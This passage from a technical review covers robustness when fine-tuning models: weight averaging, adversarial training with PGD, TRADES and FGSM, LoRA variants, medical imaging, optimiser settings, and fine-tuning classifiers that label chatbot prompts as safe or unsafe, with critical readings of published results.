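Fine-tuning lowered the model's counting score by about 11 points. Averaging the weights with α = 0.6 recovered about 3 of those points but lost 7 on the new task, and no average matched the fine-tuned model at navigation. At α = 0.5, accuracy on real-world scenes was about 20 points lower than in either of the two models being averaged. Each score had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The straight line between the two sets of weights evidently passed through a model that was much worse at this one ability, although several other benchmarks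 showed no such dip.

In a smaller experiment, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise clothing and then to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. They tried twelve ways of controlling how the weights moved, including penalties on how far they moved, and the best kept accuracy on clothing at only about half. Penalising changes in the network's outputs on random inputs kept it at 86.4%. The distance the weights move is a poor guide to what the network has forgotten, because a small movement can change its behaviour more than a large one.

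WiSE-FT remains popular because it takes little extra compute. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) uses it in a clothing search system to balance accuracy on the company's own products against keeping more general abilities. The developers tried ten values of α and picked the best one on the same benchmarks they used to report results. They argue that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is probably true, but the best of ten noisy scores still overestimates performance somewhat on average. Choosing α on a separate validation set would remove this bias.

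All of these results concern distribution shift, scarce data or forgetting, so they do not show that averaging with pretrained weights helps against perturbations. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) uses averaging to resist attacks, but it combines weights from successive epochs of adversarial training and does not include the pretrained weights.

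There is little reason to expect WiSE-FT to raise robust accuracy for an ordinary pretrained model. Zhang, Sang and colleagues' linear probes kept all their pretrained features and were less robust than the fully fine-tuned models on every dataset, so moving back towards the pretrained weights would make the model more vulnerable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was highest near step 400, so the weights from that stage would be more promising to average with the final weights.

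## Experiments on adversarial training during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves image models easy to attack. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answers on the attacked inputs. This reliably raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy, by a few to forty percentage points.

### One training step and its cost

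Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted alteration of each photograph:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the developer's. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, θ contains only the trainable weights, but the attack still runs through the whole model. PGD approximates the inner maximisation. For the lesion classifier, one training step would be:

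1. Draw a batch of photographs with their diagnoses.
2. Run several rounds of PGD on each photograph, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked photographs, with the original diagnoses as the correct answers.
4. Update the trainable weights to reduce that loss.

Adversarial training creates new attacks for each batch because the previous update may have made the old ones useless. Training on fixed alterations is a different, milder method, even when it has a similar name. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) used set levels of blur and noise and found little or no change in accuracy on clean pictures.

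Each round of PGD takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) measured training time for Swin, a relative of the Vision Transformer, over 40 epochs on Caltech-256. Using seven rounds of PGD per step increased the time for full fine-tuning from 2.3 to 13.5 hours, and for linear probing from 0.7 to 12.0 hours. Linear probing loses most of its usual speed advantage because computing each attack requires backpropagating the loss through the frozen layers to the image.

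### TRADES and its coefficient

Standard adversarial training uses only attacked pictures and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the loss that Zhang and colleagues designed around their split of robust error into natural and boundary error, adds one:

L_TRADES = L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the clean picture and f(x′) its list for the attacked one. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two lists differ:

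KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ)

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.6 on the attacked copy. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The divergence makes up about two thirds of the total loss with β = 1 and more than nine tenths with β = 6. TRADES is ordinary training at β = 0. If β is very large, the model can reduce the loss most easily by giving every photograph the same answer, which no attack can change.

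Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of ten values of β and attacked each trained model with 20-step PGD, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the points of robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost, compared with the row above.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points gained per point lost |
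|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

Each increase in β raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and the gain per point lost generally shrank as β grew. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and removed less than two points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 added one point of robust accuracy and removed two points of clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and removed only a quarter of a point of clean accuracy.

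TRADES can outperform standard adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training. Raising β to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.9%. In *FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, however, TRADES gave slightly better clean scores than standard adversarial training and noticeably worse scores under PGD on every dataset.

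### The price in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, started from ordinary pretrained models and compared adversarial fine-tuning with ordinary training on the same datasets. They also tried to make LoRA work better for this purpose. When they compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, they found especially large differences in the layer normalisation, which rescales the signals before each attention layer and feed-forward network. Plain LoRA leaves those scales frozen. FullLoRA puts a new, trainable normalisation in front of each pair of thin matrices:

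h = Wx + BA · LN(x)

It also adds such pairs to the layer that embeds the image patches and to the head. Ordinary LoRA lets the developer merge the product BA into W after training, but that is not possible here because the normalisation depends on the input.

The results below are for ViT-Base. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial, full fine-tuning | Adversarial, LoRA | Adversarial, FullLoRA |
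|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% / 0% | 82.8% / 48.3% | 84.1% / 45.1% | 87.2% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% / 0% | 61.0% / 27.5% | 63.9% / 22.5% | 61.2% / 25.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9% / 0% | 44.8% / 22.1% | 45.1% / 18.4% | 45.3% / 20.8% |
| Imagenette | 98.0% / 0% | 93.4% / 67.6% | 94.0% / 60.0% | 93.5% / 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 85.8% / 0% | 73.8% / 47.4% | 73.8% / 42.3% | 74.0% / 45.2% |

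Adversarial training raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy in every case, but the size of the tradeoff varies widely. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training with full fine-tuning raises robust accuracy by 68 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than five. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raises robust accuracy by 22 points and lowers clean accuracy by 40.

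The choice of which weights to train matters less. Plain LoRA is three to eight points less robust than full fine-tuning and at most three points more accurate on clean images. FullLoRA recovers about half or more of the lost robustness, and on CIFAR-10 it beats plain LoRA on both measures. Raising its rank from 8 to 64 improved both by about two points, so a low rank seems to limit adversarial fine-tuning rather than protect the model. FullLoRA trains about 5% as many weights as full fine-tuning but still takes 75% as long on CIFAR-10, because generating the attacks takes most of the computation.

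### Forty pretrained models, two losses and three protocols

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, published in August 2025, is a much broader comparison. It combines 40 pretrained models, or backbones, with two losses (standard adversarial training, and TRADES with β fixed at 1) and three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. Fine-tuning every combination on six datasets produces 1,440 models. The datasets are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, and cover objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite imagery.

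All training attacks used the ℓ∞ norm with a limit of 4/255. The researchers tested each model on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under AutoAttack with three norms, two of which were not used in training. This produced 7,200 measurements, of which the 1,440 on clean images measure accuracy rather than robustness.

The study scores each configuration by adding up its accuracies over six datasets and five tests, so a perfect score is 30. The best scores were 19.79 for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning (an average accuracy of 66%), 7.73 for 5 epochs (26%) and 9.13 for linear probing (30%). The study reports the 50-epoch score as 61% higher than the 5-epoch score and 53% higher than the linear-probing score, but it is 156% and 117% higher. The published percentages are roughly how far the other two scores fall below the 50-epoch score.

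| Protocol | Best configuration | Median configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 66% | 36% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 26% | 6% |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 30% | 11% |

A model that always gave the same answer would average about 2%, so half of the configurations trained for 5 epochs learned very little. The batch size probably explains this. The flower dataset has 1,020 training pictures and each batch holds up to 1,042, so the weights are updated once per epoch, or five times in total. The result is a reason to avoid very short adversarial training, but it is weak evidence about five epochs on a large dataset.

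The best configuration overall was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on a large version of ImageNet, fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES. The same backbone scored 15.99 with standard adversarial training. TRADES was also better on average, especially for large models. Part of its advantage may come from clean accuracy, which TRADES optimises directly and which counts towards the total score.

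### When robust pretraining pays

Five of the 40 backbones had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. According to the study, robust pretraining is the clear winner when fine-tuning is limited to 5 epochs or to the head. This conclusion is based on a second score, the Borda score, which adds up points for each configuration's rank on each dataset and test. By that score, robustly pretrained models take the first four places after 5 epochs and the first eight after linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them is only ninth.

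Those rankings mix different architectures, but the study's tables also allow a comparison between ordinary and robust pretraining of the same architecture on ImageNet-1k. Each cell below gives the average accuracy after ordinary pretraining, then after robust pretraining, all with TRADES.

| Architecture | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 23% / 44% | 18% / 4% | 10% / 23% |
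| ResNet-50 | 30% / 33% | 11% / 14% | 10% / 17% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52% / 49% | 18% / 20% | 15% / 25% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 55% / 55% | 21% / 11% | 19% / 11% |
| ViT-Base | 42% / 31% | 14% / 10% | 14% / 6% |

Under linear probing, robust pretraining helps all three smaller architectures but hurts the two large ones. After 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, it raises the Borda score of all five but the average accuracy of only two. A likely reason is that a model with ordinary pretraining classifies many clean and blurred images correctly but almost no attacked ones, while a robustly pretrained model gets a modest share right on every test. That consistency helps a model's ranking more than its average. If this explanation is right, the disagreement between the scores reflects a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, but only the separate accuracies could confirm this. The paper's ranking tables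 combine them, though the project's public repository has the individual measurements.

The study also recommends fine-tuning a robustly pretrained model with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because models that switched did best on five of six datasets. But all five robust backbones were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so every switch was to TRADES, which did better in general. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.041 suggests. If both choices were equally likely to win on each dataset, five or more wins out of six would happen 11% of the time.

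*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that accuracies on the five tests were strongly correlated across the configurations trained for 50 epochs, and that clean accuracy was most closely related to accuracy under common corruptions. A backbone that does well on one test therefore tends to do well on the others. The best configurations for Caltech101 and for the satellite images exceeded 80% on all five tests. But the study includes no models fine-tuned only on clean images, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, robust training lowered clean accuracy.

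### Starting from a robust linear probe

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found a stronger benefit from robust pretraining. They fine-tuned ViT-Base and Swin adversarially on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and robust pretraining improved robust accuracy with every fine-tuning method they tried. With ordinary pretraining, no parameter-efficient method exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Yuan and colleagues' LoRA models did much better on CIFAR-10 after ordinary pretraining, so the low robust accuracy may depend on the dataset and on settings such as the rank.

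With robust pretraining, full fine-tuning was no longer the best choice. For ViT-Base, it averaged 80.2% clean and 44.2% robust accuracy over the two datasets. The parameter-efficient methods did better on both measures, with adapters averaging 83.1% and 49.6% and LoRA averaging 82.6% and 50.7%.

This is partly because the head starts with random weights, so early updates can damage the robust features beneath it. Hua and colleagues therefore train the head first, with adversarial linear probing, and then fine-tune adversarially. Their method is the adversarial counterpart of the two-stage method from the 2022 work on feature distortion. Averaged over five datasets, it improved clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4.

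Zhao and Bagchi repeated the procedure with Swin on Stanford Dogs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under ten rounds of PGD.

| Adversarial training method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 69.1% / 39.3% | 65.3% / 24.5% |
| Linear probing only | 91.5% / 69.0% | 88.0% / 34.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 89.4% / 64.6% | 86.2% / 36.6% |

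The robust head improved clean accuracy after full fine-tuning by about 20 points and robust accuracy by 12 to 25 points. But at the smaller limit, the model scored higher on both measures after the linear probe than after the full fine-tuning that followed. At the larger limit, full fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised robust accuracy slightly.

Stanford Dogs is unusually favourable to linear probing because its images come from ImageNet, on which the model was pretrained. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, linear probing reached only 85.5% clean and 35.2% robust accuracy, compared with 91.5% and 60.1% for full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues suggest predicting whether linear probing will suffice by first comparing it with full fine-tuning without adversarial training, which takes little compute. If the two methods have similar clean accuracy, the pretrained features suit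 the task and adversarial linear probing should preserve their robustness. Dermatoscopic photographs differ so much from ImageNet images that a lesion classifier would probably need more than a new head.

### Single-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the rounds of PGD with one large step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

With a single-step attack, each training step needs two passes through the network instead of the eight required with seven rounds of PGD, and Zhao and Bagchi measured a fourfold reduction in training time. However, single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the single-step attack but suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD. This often happens when a model is trained from scratch with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

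Zhao and Bagchi found no such collapse when they fine-tuned robustly pretrained models with perturbation limits of 4/255 or 8/255. Averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, Swin models trained with FGSM at 4/255 had 0.4 points less robust accuracy and 0.4 points more clean accuracy than those trained with PGD. At 8/255, their robust accuracy was 1.4 points lower and their clean accuracy 1.2 points higher. This very small tradeoff probably arises because the single-step attack is weaker. Two popular safeguards against overfitting, a random starting point and a penalty on misaligned gradients, brought no clear improvement.

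At 16/255, full fine-tuning with FGSM collapsed, losing 6 points of clean accuracy and 10 points of robust accuracy relative to PGD. Linear probing remained stable even at 32/255, perhaps because it cannot alter the features. Zhao and Bagchi did not test models with ordinary pretraining, so the results are less certain for those models.

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracies of the dog and flower models by several points but left the average gap between FGSM and PGD training at half a point or less. Using FGSM for both stages of the robust linear start on Stanford Dogs cut the time from 749 to 182 minutes, with almost the same accuracies at 4/255.

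### Medical images and separate normalisation

Earlier work on medical images found the same tradeoff. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained ResNets of four sizes to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images and disease in retinal scans. They first trained each network from scratch in the ordinary way, then continued with adversarial training. Under the strongest attacks they report, adversarial training raised accuracy by more than 60 points for X-rays, 73 for skin images and 46 for retinal scans.

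The table compares clean accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% → 94.0% | 95.5% → 88.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% → 88.3% | 95.0% → 89.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% → 84.9% | 95.1% → 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% → 89.9% | 95.2% → 89.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points. The table omits retinal scans because the paper's clean accuracies for them after ordinary training are identical to those for skin images in all four ResNets, which looks like a copying error. After adversarial training, clean accuracy on the scans was between 63% and 89%, so it probably fell too. The paper's two tables use different attack strengths, so comparing accuracy under attack across them would understate the gain.

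Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, had already proposed a way to avoid the loss. Their network, ResNet-50, uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a signal's average over a batch of pictures, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and shift. Attacked pictures produce different statistics from clean ones. Dual batch normalisation gives each kind its own normalisation layers and shares all other weights:

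min E[ L(x, y; θ, γ) + max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ, γ′) ]

In this formula, γ is the set of normalisation weights for clean pictures, γ′ is the set for attacked ones, and θ is everything else.

Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on X-rays, CT scans and knee MRI scans. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. When clean and adversarial images shared normalisation layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on clean images for the two small datasets. The drop was less clear for the set of 191,027 X-rays, which is consistent with the theory that more data reduces the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They found no significant difference from ordinary training when the two kinds of image had separate normalisation layers.

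The evidence that the new model is as accurate as the ordinary one is weaker than it sounds, because the X-ray test set had only 202 images and a difference had to reach p < 0.001 to count as significant. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the new model was slightly worse for several conditions, including an enlarged heart.

A more basic problem is that the model's clean accuracy and its robustness depend on different normalisation layers, and a clinic does not know which pictures an attacker has altered. If it uses the layers for clean pictures on every picture, it loses robustness, and if it uses the layers for attacked pictures, it loses clean accuracy. Unless the clinic can detect attacks, it therefore still has to choose between accuracy and robustness when it uses the model.

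Later methods also use separation, in other forms. TWINS, from 2023, fine-tunes two linked networks, one of which keeps the normalisation statistics from pretraining. AutoLoRA, from the same year, trains a low-rank branch on clean pictures and the main network on attacked ones. For Vision Transformers, which do not normalise over batches, other researchers have trained separate classification tokens for clean and attacked pictures. A classification token is the input from which the model reads its answer. The researchers then averaged the resulting models to choose a balance between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on attacked ones. Hua and colleagues report that full fine-tuning from a robust linear head did better than both TWINS and AutoLoRA.

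*VanillaBench* (2026) compared published robust models with ordinary ones and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy when both had the same architecture. On ImageNet, the robust models had clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, while the best ordinary model reached 93.6%. Some robust models matched or exceeded the ordinary reference, but only for CIFAR-10 attacks measured with the ℓ2 norm.

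Recent work has achieved more robustness for small losses of clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) proposes ARAFT, a method for models that recognise a place by finding a matching photograph. The researchers tested every epoch and recorded the best robust score within a given loss of clean accuracy. On the SuperVLAD model, ARAFT reached a robust score of 47.3% while losing 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training lost 9.5 points in its first three epochs and never produced a robust model within a five-point limit. It eventually reached 56.1%, higher than ARAFT's best score within that limit, but it overtook ARAFT only after losing more than 14 points of clean accuracy.

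## Experiments on optimiser settings, training length and reinforcement learning

Developers usually choose the learning rate and other optimiser settings for clean accuracy, but these settings also affect robustness. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied four of them one at a time. They trained image classifiers from scratch, so their results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning.

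Their optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights θ after each batch of pictures in two steps:

v ← μv + g + λθ

θ ← θ − ηv

Here g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the batch. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Momentum μ carries over part of the previous step, and weight decay λ pulls the weights towards zero. The defaults were η = 0.1, μ = 0.9, λ = 0.0005 and 128 pictures per batch.

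The study used two attacks that don't require access to the model's weights. The transfer attack used ten other models, trained with default settings, to find alterations that fooled them, then tried those alterations on the target. The query attack, Square Attack, sent altered pictures to the target and adjusted them according to its scores, with 500 tries per picture, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows. Both attacks limited alterations to 8/255. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models have almost no robust accuracy at that limit when the attacker knows the weights, so the figures below, for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, describe resistance to weaker attackers only.

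| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises accuracy under transfer attack by 31 points but lowers both clean accuracy and accuracy under query attack by 6 points. Clean accuracy and resistance to query attacks mostly rise together, so a developer worried only about query attacks faces no tradeoff over most of this range.

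Zimmer and Karame report improvements of up to 64% against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks, in percentage points. Both results come from groups of three models, each trained on a separate third of the data, with their scores averaged. Lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 raised a group's accuracy under transfer attack from 2% to 66% but reduced its clean accuracy from 92% to 83%. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under query attack from 20% to 48% and clean accuracy from 75% to 92%. For a single model, the largest difference under query attack was 16 points.

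On ImageNet, a low learning rate gave a much worse tradeoff. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attack by 9 points but reduced clean accuracy and accuracy under query attack by 22 points each.

### Why smoothness matters

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to the smoothness of the loss. A loss is smooth if its slope changes slowly as the picture changes. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature in any direction, so a smoother model has a lower value.

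The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve where training ends. Take a single weight w with loss (h/2)w², where h is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent gives

w ← (1 − ηh) · w

The weight settles only if ηh is below 2. Otherwise, each step overshoots the minimum by at least as much as the last. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out curvatures above 20, while a rate of 0.001 allows up to 2,000. Real training is noisier, but the inverse relationship between learning rate and curvature roughly holds. Models in flat regions of weight space also tend to have a loss that changes smoothly as the input picture changes. The study confirmed on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that lower learning rates gave less smooth models.

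Smoothness helps against query-based attacks because the attacker has to change the picture more. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the answer changes, and its slope at the original picture is 1. If the slope is constant, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. If the curvature is 4, the loss rises by δ + 2δ² over a distance δ, so a distance of 0.5 is enough.

A transfer attack uses an alteration made for one model against another, and it works if the two models' gradients point in similar directions. At high learning rates, the median cosine similarity between the gradients of the attacker's model and the target was about 0.25. At low rates it approached zero, so a change that raised one model's loss had little effect on the other's.

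The paper's theory supports only part of this account. It gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers, which is a sum of one fraction for each model. The target's fraction is

r / ( m − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε² )

where r is the target's average loss, m is its smallest loss on any wrong label, B is its largest gradient, S is the highest similarity between the two models' gradients and σ is the target's curvature. Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. But a larger σ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Only the lower similarity S pulls the bound down, so the theory favours dissimilar gradients, not roughness itself, as the protection against transfer. The error does not affect the measured accuracies.

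### Other settings and a joint search

Lower weight decay and larger batches also improved resistance to transfer attacks, mostly in groups of models trained on separate data. With a weight decay of 0.000002, such groups reached 77% accuracy on clean inputs and 65% under transfer attack.

The result for momentum fits the explanation less well. When successive gradients point in the same direction, a momentum of μ multiplies the step by 1/(1 − μ), which is 10 for μ = 0.9 and 100 for μ = 0.99. More momentum should therefore act like a higher learning rate and improve robustness to query attacks, but Zimmer and Karame report the opposite. For a single model, accuracy under query attack stayed at 28% or 29% for every momentum from 0.8 to 0.95 and fell to 17% only at 0.99. Clean accuracy also fell at 0.99, from 95% to 84%, so training had probably become unstable.

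The researchers then searched 100 combinations of settings for ones that did well on clean pictures and under both attacks. The best single model had an accuracy of 87% on clean pictures, 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. The researchers compare it with the average of their earlier models, which had a clean accuracy of 92%. Its clean accuracy was about 8 points lower than with the default settings. Adversarial training reached 86%, 69% and 68% on the same three measures, so it was far more robust and its clean accuracy was one point lower, although it can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

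In fine-tuning, a low learning rate might even help a transfer attacker, because it keeps the weights close to those of a pretrained model that the attacker can often download. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed on a pretrained model also fooled its fine-tuned versions. Training from scratch gives the attacker no such starting point. These results therefore don't justify lowering a lesion classifier's learning rate to protect it from attacks.

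### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

The learning rate can also determine which fine-tuning method looks better. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. They used two language models, each with 400 million weights and the same pretraining data: an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. They fine-tuned both on 29,095 labelled prompts and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

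Following earlier work, the researchers set the learning rate to 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs each, the fully fine-tuned encoder averaged 84.6% and the LoRA encoder 82.6%. They then tried six learning rates for each method and scored the models on separate validation prompts. How the two methods compared depended on the learning rates.

| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
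|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 for LoRA, 0.00002 for full fine-tuning | 83.6% | about 86.6% |
| 0.0001 for both | at least 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Best rate for each | 86.9% | 86.8% |

Full fine-tuning seems to be three points better than LoRA at the preset learning rates, but LoRA seems to be at least three points better when both use a rate of 0.0001. When each method uses its best rate, they are practically equal. In a repeat on the test set with 15 runs per method, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference lay well within the two-point margin the researchers had chosen in advance to define equivalence.

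A shared learning rate is unfair because the same number produces different changes in the two methods. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W. One step of gradient descent in full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. LoRA computes with W₀ + s · BA, where s is the scaling factor and B starts at zero. Its first step changes B by −ηs · GAᵀ, which changes the whole matrix by

ΔW = −ηs² · G AᵀA

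The size of the change now depends on s and on the random starting values in A. Alderete and colleagues used s = 16, so s² is 256. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so the factor would be different, but the two methods' steps would still not be equal.

Li and colleagues compared seven methods on ViT-Base, but the learning rate also differed in most of those comparisons. In the encoder experiment, LoRA gained 1.9 points from a better learning rate. An effect of that size on robust accuracy could change the ranking of methods whose Pareto areas differ by 0.01.

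### What the model learns to write

The training target also mattered more than the choice of method. Alderete and colleagues trained some decoders to write only a verdict and others to add a one-sentence reason after it, which a larger model had supplied. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at test time, but learning to write it changes the weights.

The table shows how these decoders did on familiar prompts and on two collections from other sources. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request or merely resemble one. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, so a lower percentage is better. The last row shows Ministral 3 8B, a general model about twenty times larger that received instructions but no training for the task.

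| Model and target | Familiar prompts | WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, verdict | 78.7% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict | 81.3% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| LoRA, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict and reason | 82.6% | 68.7% | 34.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 2.6% |

Adding a reason improved every score for both methods, so there was no tradeoff. On familiar prompts, LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning gained 1.3, which closed the gap between them. Part of LoRA's gain may come from the preset learning rate, since the verdict-only model scored 1.7 points higher when the researchers halved its rate.

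Adding the same fixed sentence after every verdict did not help LoRA, which scored 78.2%, slightly below the verdict-only model. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence provided almost no further training signal. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%, and reasons taken from any prompt gave 80.3%. The content of the reason therefore matters, although even a mismatched reason helps somewhat.

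Compared with Ministral, the small trained models are better on familiar prompts and worse on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. The models also differ in size, family and pretraining, so this apparent tradeoff may not come from fine-tuning. A better reference is the decoder before fine-tuning, which scored 48.0% on familiar prompts and 47.0% on WildJailbreak, both close to guessing. Fine-tuning improved both scores.

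The researchers also altered the familiar prompts directly. Changes to spacing and quotation marks left the gap between the two encoders at 2.0 to 2.2 points. Capital letters had a much larger effect, lowering the models' scores by 8 to 23 points. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.8 points on ordinary prompts but trailed it by 2.9 points on prompts in capitals, so choosing between those two models involves a tradeoff, at least at the preset learning rates. On the encoder, capital letters widened full fine-tuning's lead, so neither method is generally more robust to them. All the tests on altered prompts and other sources used the preset rates, so the tuned encoders may not perform equally on them.

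### Muon and Adam

Another choice is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the usual one for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. Muon, a newer optimiser, splits the gradient of a whole weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all non-zero strengths to one. If a gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, SGD moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

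Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, pretrained image and language models with each optimiser, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They tested the image models on Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen common corruptions and the language models on text with typing errors. They scored the language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

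| Model and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted pictures | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-Small, accuracy on corrupted pictures | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on mistyped text | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on mistyped text | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |

Muon's lead over Adam is clear in the first three rows, where the results varied little across three runs. GPT-2 Medium was run only once. On ResNet-18, Muon is only 0.3 points ahead of SGD, which is too small a difference to tell which is better.

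Muon's advantage, like that of the newer ResNets on the same test, may just reflect higher overall accuracy. The researchers chose each optimiser's settings by clean accuracy, so comparing the accuracy drops would be more informative about robustness.

As further evidence, they report the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. At the last layer of ViT-Small, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. A larger margin means that the scores can shift further before the answer changes. But multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant above 1 also enlarges the margin, without changing any answer, so the 5% difference between Muon and Adam is weak evidence.

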